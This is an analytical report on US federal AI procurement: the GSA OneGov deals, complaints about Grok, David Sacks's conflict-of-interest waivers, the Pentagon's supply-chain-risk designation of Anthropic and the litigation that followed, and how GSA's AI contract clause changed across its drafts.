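| Mar 16, 2026 | Senator Elizabeth Warren | Defense Secretary | Grok in classified military systems |

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, led a coalition that wrote three times to Russell Vought, the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). In the first letter, Public Citizen (2025) and more than 30 other groups argued that Grok failed to meet the administration's own rules. A July executive order requires the language models that agencies buy to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, and under an OMB memo, agencies must stop using AI systems whose risks they can't properly reduce. The groups asked OMB to ban Grok the same week it returned to the schedule. Axios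 points out that most of them oppose many of Trump's policies and were using his AI policy for their own ends, though their reading of the rules could still be correct.

Public Citizen's *Urgent Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2025) asked OMB to suspend the OneGov deployment until someone checked whether Grok complied, and to publish any safety tests. FedScoop's *Advocacy groups escalate fight over Grok in government after OneGov deal* reports that neither GSA nor OMB responded to its questions about the letter, while xAI sent an automatic reply reading "Legacy Media Lies". After Grok began producing sexualized images of minors and of women who had not consented, Public Citizen's *Third Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2026) also asked for an investigation into how the government had approved Grok.

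These letters are about safety and bias and do not accuse any official of having a financial stake in xAI. They could still support a charge of favoritism if GSA passed Grok with test results for which it would have failed another company's model. Showing that would require GSA's results for both Grok and its competitors.

Edward Forst, Trump's nominee to run GSA, told senators at a hearing in October 2025 that he had played no part in the Grok decision. He conceded that buying a tool with Grok's history was not "the signal we would necessarily want to send" (FedScoop, *GSA nominee open to reviewing Grok AI selection process*, 2025). He promised to look into the selection process and correct any gaps, but would not commit to pausing Grok's use in the meantime.

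Fortune (2026) describes Grok's release to the military alongside ChatGPT. The Pentagon made its own decisions about Grok, so Warren's letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth doesn't directly concern OneGov. But the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) cites reports that GSA was among the agencies that had raised concerns about Grok. According to Public Citizen's *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety*, which draws on a Wall Street Journal report, GSA officials had warned that the model was overly compliant and open to manipulation. The warnings are hard to reconcile with GSA's assurance in September 2025 that Grok 4 had passed its tests, unless they concerned a later version or the stricter demands of classified work.

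### What Kratsios told the Senate

The October letter relies heavily on testimony that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, gave to a Senate subcommittee on September 10, 2025. According to Public Citizen, he confirmed that Grok's reported behavior, including antisemitic responses, Holocaust denial and ideological bias, was "precisely the conduct" the executive order prohibits. The official transcript, the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2026), supports only part of this account.

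When Senator Jacky Rosen brought up Grok's antisemitic tirades, Kratsios conceded that her examples "obviously aren't true seeking and accurate" and said the order was meant to prevent such behavior. But he did not say that Grok as a product violated the order, and Holocaust denial did not come up in any of the four exchanges the groups quote.

The groups also misplace one of Kratsios's answers. They write that Senator Ed Markey showed him a post by Grok, and that Kratsios then agreed that a model that "wasn't truth-seeking or accurate" would violate the order. In the transcript, Kratsios gave that answer earlier, to a general question about models trained to adopt a political viewpoint. Markey then read out the post, which stated that xAI had tried to train Grok "to appeal to the right", and asked whether xAI should lose its eligibility for federal contracts.

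Kratsios was describing how the rule would work once it was finished. His reply began with "Yes", which appears to support Public Citizen's case even more than the line the group quoted, but he then said the restrictions would apply to models that failed a standard set by guidance "yet to be promulgated". OMB was still writing that guidance two weeks before the Grok deal.

Kratsios is also a poor source on how the deal came about, since he told a House hearing in January 2026 that he was "not personally involved" in the decision to buy Grok (Lima-Strong, 2026, *OSTP Director Kratsios Testifies on Trump AI Action Plan*).

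### David Sacks's investments and waivers

The most detailed conflict-of-interest complaints concern David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in January 2025. Sacks was a special government employee and remained a partner at his investment firm, Craft Ventures. According to Nextgov's *Democrats launch ethics investigation into AI and crypto czar David Sacks*, the White House gave him conflict-of-interest waivers in March and July 2025. Sacks and Craft sold more than $200 million in digital assets, and the July waiver described sales of AI investments.

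The stakes he kept were a small percentage of his total investments, but a small percentage of a very large fortune can still be a "heck of a lot of money", as an ethics expert quoted by Nextgov put it. Much of the disagreement about the waivers is over whether to judge the stakes by percentage or by dollar amount.

A New York Times investigation later in 2025 counted 708 technology investments held by Sacks and his firm, 449 of them in companies with ties to AI, according to Gizmodo. The second figure is less significant than it sounds, because nearly every software company now advertises some AI feature. A stake in one company with a OneGov deal would matter more here than hundreds of stakes in small software firms.

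Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, told Michigan Public (2025) that these were "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to "a presidential pardon in advance". The comparison is a little unfair, since Congress wrote waivers into the law and a pardon, unlike a waiver, needs no finding about the size of anyone's investments. But Clark's main complaint is that the White House did not do the rigorous analysis that should justify a waiver, and the existence of a waiver doesn't show that it did.

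A spokesperson for Sacks told the Times that he had no conflict, and dozens of his friends in the technology industry defended him on X. Some of the criticism goes too far. The main conflict-of-interest law did apply to Sacks, which is why he needed waivers, but Public Citizen's *David Sacks’ Financial Conflicts Mean He Can No Longer Credibly Serve* says his status as a special government employee exempted him from key "anti-corruption laws".

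In September 2025, Warren and Representative Melanie Stansbury also questioned whether Sacks had exceeded the limit on special government employees, who may work only 130 days in any 365-day period, or about two and a half days a week. The lawmakers calculated that he would have reached the limit on July 25 if he had worked every business day since the inauguration (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren, Stansbury, Members of Congress Launch Investigation*, 2025). They did not know how many days he had worked, and he reportedly divided his time between Washington and Silicon Valley. He may well have stayed within the limit, but confirming this would require the White House's count of his days.

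Sacks left the post in March 2026, when his 130 days ran out, according to *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026). He became co-chair, with Kratsios, of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) notes that almost all of the council's first 13 members were current or former chief executives of major technology companies. Sacks evidently kept some standing on AI, because CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still called him Trump's top adviser on the subject in September 2026. Later that month, Gold (2026) wrote about a new adviser in *New Trump AI adviser won't fix industry's problems*.

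None of these critics ties Sacks to a OneGov decision. He was one of the three officials who signed the AI Action Plan, so he helped set the policy that GSA cited for the deals, but that is different from choosing vendors or prices. No evidence shows that he was the "WH" in Gruenbaum's email, though he handled AI policy at the White House and had worked with Musk at PayPal. He is known to have publicly criticized one OneGov vendor, Anthropic.

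## Anthropic's removal and return, and the dispute over GSA's contract terms

Anthropic made federal agencies the same $1 offer as OpenAI, and six months later President Trump ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Comparing the two companies is the best test of whether a nearly free offer secures political favor, but it is imperfect because they also differed in their policy views and their leaders' donations.

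### The $1 deal and Sacks's criticism

When GSA announced Anthropic's deal in August 2025, Josh Gruenbaum credited "President Trump's AI Action Plan", as officials did with every vendor. In the release, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke about American leadership in AI but mentioned neither Trump nor the plan. Sam Altman had named both the week before. The omission was hardly a protest, since Anthropic had welcomed much of the plan when it came out.

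Anthropic's disagreements with the White House were mainly about regulation. The company opposed a moratorium on state AI laws, and in September 2025 it endorsed California's SB 53, which has since become law and requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety practices. In October, David Sacks accused Anthropic on X of "regulatory capture" through fear-mongering, meaning that it was using fear to win support for rules that would hurt smaller competitors.

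Amodei replied a week later in a public statement. He pointed out that SB 53 exempts smaller companies, and he listed areas where Anthropic and the administration agreed or worked together, including the $1 offer through GSA. So by then, at least, Anthropic hoped the deal would count in its favor politically. That doesn't show it made the offer for this reason, since Amodei was answering an attack and would naturally have cited whatever helped.

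Criticism from Sacks, a White House adviser, had no visible effect on purchasing. In December the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gave Claude to all its staff under the OneGov deal, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*.

### The Pentagon's ultimatum

Anthropic's trouble began with a separate $200 million contract with the Defense Department. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Warren (2026) writes that the department agreed in July 2025 to terms barring the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. According to the letter, Hegseth then published a memo on January 9, 2026, under which the department would contract only with AI companies that allow "any lawful use" of their models.

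On February 24, Hegseth reportedly gave Amodei three days to drop the restrictions. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defense work, or compel it to provide its services under the Defense Production Act, an emergency law. Amodei answered that the company could not agree "in good conscience". As Warren observed, the threats contradict each other, because one treats Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

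The Pentagon had a real concern, because a military that depends on a model has reason not to let the supplier decide which lawful operations the model may support. But this is mainly an argument for ending the contract. Warren noted that the department could have done that or limited Claude to unclassified systems.

The department announced a deal with OpenAI for its classified networks on February 27, hours after Hegseth declared Anthropic a risk. Altman later admitted the haste "looked opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI accepted the "any lawful use" standard, but Tillipman (2026) argues in *What Rights Do AI Companies Have in Government Contracts?* that the company also kept control of its safety systems and supplies its models only through the cloud, which may limit the Pentagon more in practice than the written restrictions Anthropic wanted. If she is right, the Pentagon cared less about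 practical limits than about who had the legal right to set them.

Both companies had made the $1 offer, so it can't explain why the administration treated them so differently. The contract dispute is the obvious explanation. No public evidence connects the Pentagon's decision to Greg Brockman's donation to MAGA Inc. five months earlier, though critics might point to it.

### Removal from the schedule

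In a social media post on February 27, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology", although he allowed a six-month phase-out. The same day, GSA announced that it was removing Anthropic from the schedule and from USAi, its platform for testing AI models. Gruenbaum said the OneGov deal was over too, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now*.

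Edward Forst, by then GSA's administrator, explained the removal by saying that the agency rejected "attempts to politicize work dedicated to America's national security" and would work with AI companies "who fit the bill". GSA also cited its responsibility under the AI Action Plan, the same policy it had cited when it let Anthropic in. The announcement mentions no fault in Claude, its price or Anthropic's work for civilian agencies.

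The national-security rationale is much weaker for civilian agencies than for the Pentagon. HHS has no obvious need for autonomous weapons, but it told staff it was disabling Claude less than three months after giving it to them. Other civilian users listed by FedScoop include Commerce Department staff, who used Claude for reports and charts, and an Energy Department laboratory, which was testing it for coding.

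### The retaliation charge and the courts

Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Hegseth and Altman on March 23. In her office's *Warren Opens Investigation into Pentagon’s Designation of Anthropic As National Security Risk* (2026), she accuses the Defense Department of retaliating against Anthropic by "weaponizing" laws that Congress meant for genuine threats. The department had previously used the designation for foreign adversaries such as China's Huawei. In her letter to Hegseth, Warren also cites Trump's "woke" remark and reports that the military used Claude in strikes on Iran after Hegseth announced the designation.

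The military's continued use of Claude in Iran is weaker evidence than it looks, because it could not have replaced Claude immediately and the formal order allowed 180 days. Trump's remark is harder to dismiss, because a supplier's politics don't affect whether its software will fail during an operation.

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the company argued that the government had punished it for its views in violation of the First Amendment, misused a national-security law and bypassed the normal process for canceling contracts.

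In the California case, which came first, the federal district court issued a preliminary injunction on March 26 that paused Trump's directive. On April 3, GSA withdrew its February announcement and restored Anthropic to its earlier position, which put Claude back in GSA's catalog. GSA attributed the change to the injunction in its notice, so Anthropic's return is not evidence of renewed favor.

Judge Rita Lin went further in August, finding that the designation was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism of the government's position in the contract talks, as Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports. She wrote that the government's actions came from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic". Her finding makes Warren's charge more than a partisan accusation, though it does not settle the matter.

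On September 25, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. The majority thought the evidence supported the department's fear that Claude might prove unreliable for the military, given the limits built into the model and an unresolved contract dispute. It also rejected the free-speech claim. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk.

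Both rulings can stand for now because the Pentagon made two parallel designations. Lin's ruling remains in effect, and the D.C. Circuit's decision does not require GSA to remove Claude again. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Morse based the prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch.

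CCIA, a technology trade association, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. Other vendors that want limits on how an agency uses their products now have to consider that the agency might respond by designating them a supply chain risk.

### The October agreement

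GSA and Anthropic announced their new agreement on October 27, a month after the Pentagon's court victory. The injunction had only required GSA to restore the old position, but GSA also negotiated a discount that runs into 2029. The Pentagon was therefore defending its label of Anthropic as a security risk while GSA was helping agencies buy more of the company's product.

Demand from agencies is the most likely reason. In *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026), Anthropic says its use across federal civilian agencies grew about 20-fold in a year. Weekly users of Claude for Government, its version for public agencies, rose about eightfold from February, but this may overstate the trend because the ban came that month.

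Wilkinson says Anthropic's relations with officials outside the Pentagon appear solid, and cites a sole-source contract, one awarded without competition, from HHS. Critics who want to examine how xAI got its deal should examine this award too. The award is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the whole administration had turned against Anthropic.

The $1 deal therefore did not protect Anthropic, and the government canceled it as part of the ban. But the critics are right that access to the federal market depended on the White House. After one post by the president, GSA dropped Anthropic within a day over the company's dispute with another department. A single White House instruction had also brought Grok back the previous August. Companies that see this have a reason to court the White House, even if offering cheap software is a poor way to do it.

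### GSA's AI contract clause

In March 2026, while the ban was in force, GSA released draft terms for buying AI, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The draft would have required vendors to license their systems for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the systems from refusing requests because of a vendor's own policies. This wording is close to Hegseth's January memo, though GSA may have reached its position independently. The draft would have made the demand Anthropic refused in the Pentagon dispute a standard condition of selling AI through GSA. It did not require vendors to retrain their models, so it is unclear what would have happened when a refusal came from a model's training.

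GSA took comments and published a revised draft on June 17. It held a listening session in July and received more than 75 further comments by the August deadline. Around the end of September, it issued the clause as a "class deviation", a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on October 19. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* reports that GSA planned to add it to the schedule in November, which would put it in the contracts that carry the OneGov offers.

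| Subject | March draft | June draft | What commenters wanted | Issued clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Any lawful government purpose, with no refusals under vendor policy | Only the purpose and scope of the contract | Narrower licensing and data-ownership terms | Overrides conflicting vendor terms; government may suspend use at any time |
| "Unbiased AI" | No "ideological dogmas", with diversity, equity and inclusion as the example | No "ideological dogma", without the example | Clearer or less political requirements | "Reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity |
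| Open models | No foreign AI components | Screening of foreign ownership based on risk | No duties for publishers that never handle government data | Duties follow the data; partial exemption for fully open models |

GSA's largest concession on permitted uses came between March and June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes the revision as "pulling back" from the sweeping license. The Professional Services Council, a contractors' group, welcomed the change in its August comments (PSC, 2026). *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) does not list a return to the broad license among the later changes, so the narrower one probably survived. Vendors had objected to the first draft, but the injunction in Anthropic's case also came in those months and may have made GSA more cautious.

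Companies and civil liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy & Technology, objected to GSA's "unbiased AI" language. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents contractors, argued that companies operating other developers' models cannot guarantee that those models are neutral, according to Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. GSA then removed most of the language, including the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments".

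Tillipman's reaction was "Hallelujah", as Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. But GSA could not abandon the idea entirely, because Trump's executive order still requires agencies to buy models that follow "unbiased AI principles". Vendors must provide documentation on those principles if asked, and the government can test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's legal director, said she did not know exactly what that phrase means. An official could probably use a phrase that unclear against a vendor they disliked.

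The argument over open models was about who should carry the legal duties. Under the June draft, a contractor would have had to pass requirements down to a model's developer, even if the developer had only published the model online and never saw government data. Nvidia argued that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship". It also cited a letter supporting open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. More than 230 companies signed the letter, including OpenAI, Google and Meta.

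GSA largely adopted Nvidia's principle, and the duties now pass only to subcontractors that handle government data. It also dropped the requirement to pass foreign-control rules down to fully open models, which publish their code and training data as well as their parameters. Open-weight models did not get that exemption, although the companies' letter was about them.

These changes are far easier to trace than any influence vendors may have gained from the $1 deals, because anyone can compare the drafts with the comments. The changes did not simply favor the most powerful companies. Palantir, a large defense and data contractor, asked GSA to withdraw the rule altogether, but GSA did not. In July, Tillipman, a law professor, proposed a test for deciding which records of the government's AI use deserve protection, and the issued clause contains a very similar definition.

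Some changes also hurt vendors. Both earlier drafts let the government suspend a model until the vendor fixed its performance problems, while the issued clause drops that condition and allows suspension at any time. GSA did cap what a contractor owes for decommissioning after a termination for cause at 25% of the affected order. But a company that falls out with the White House, as Anthropic did, could still lose its federal users without breaching its contract.
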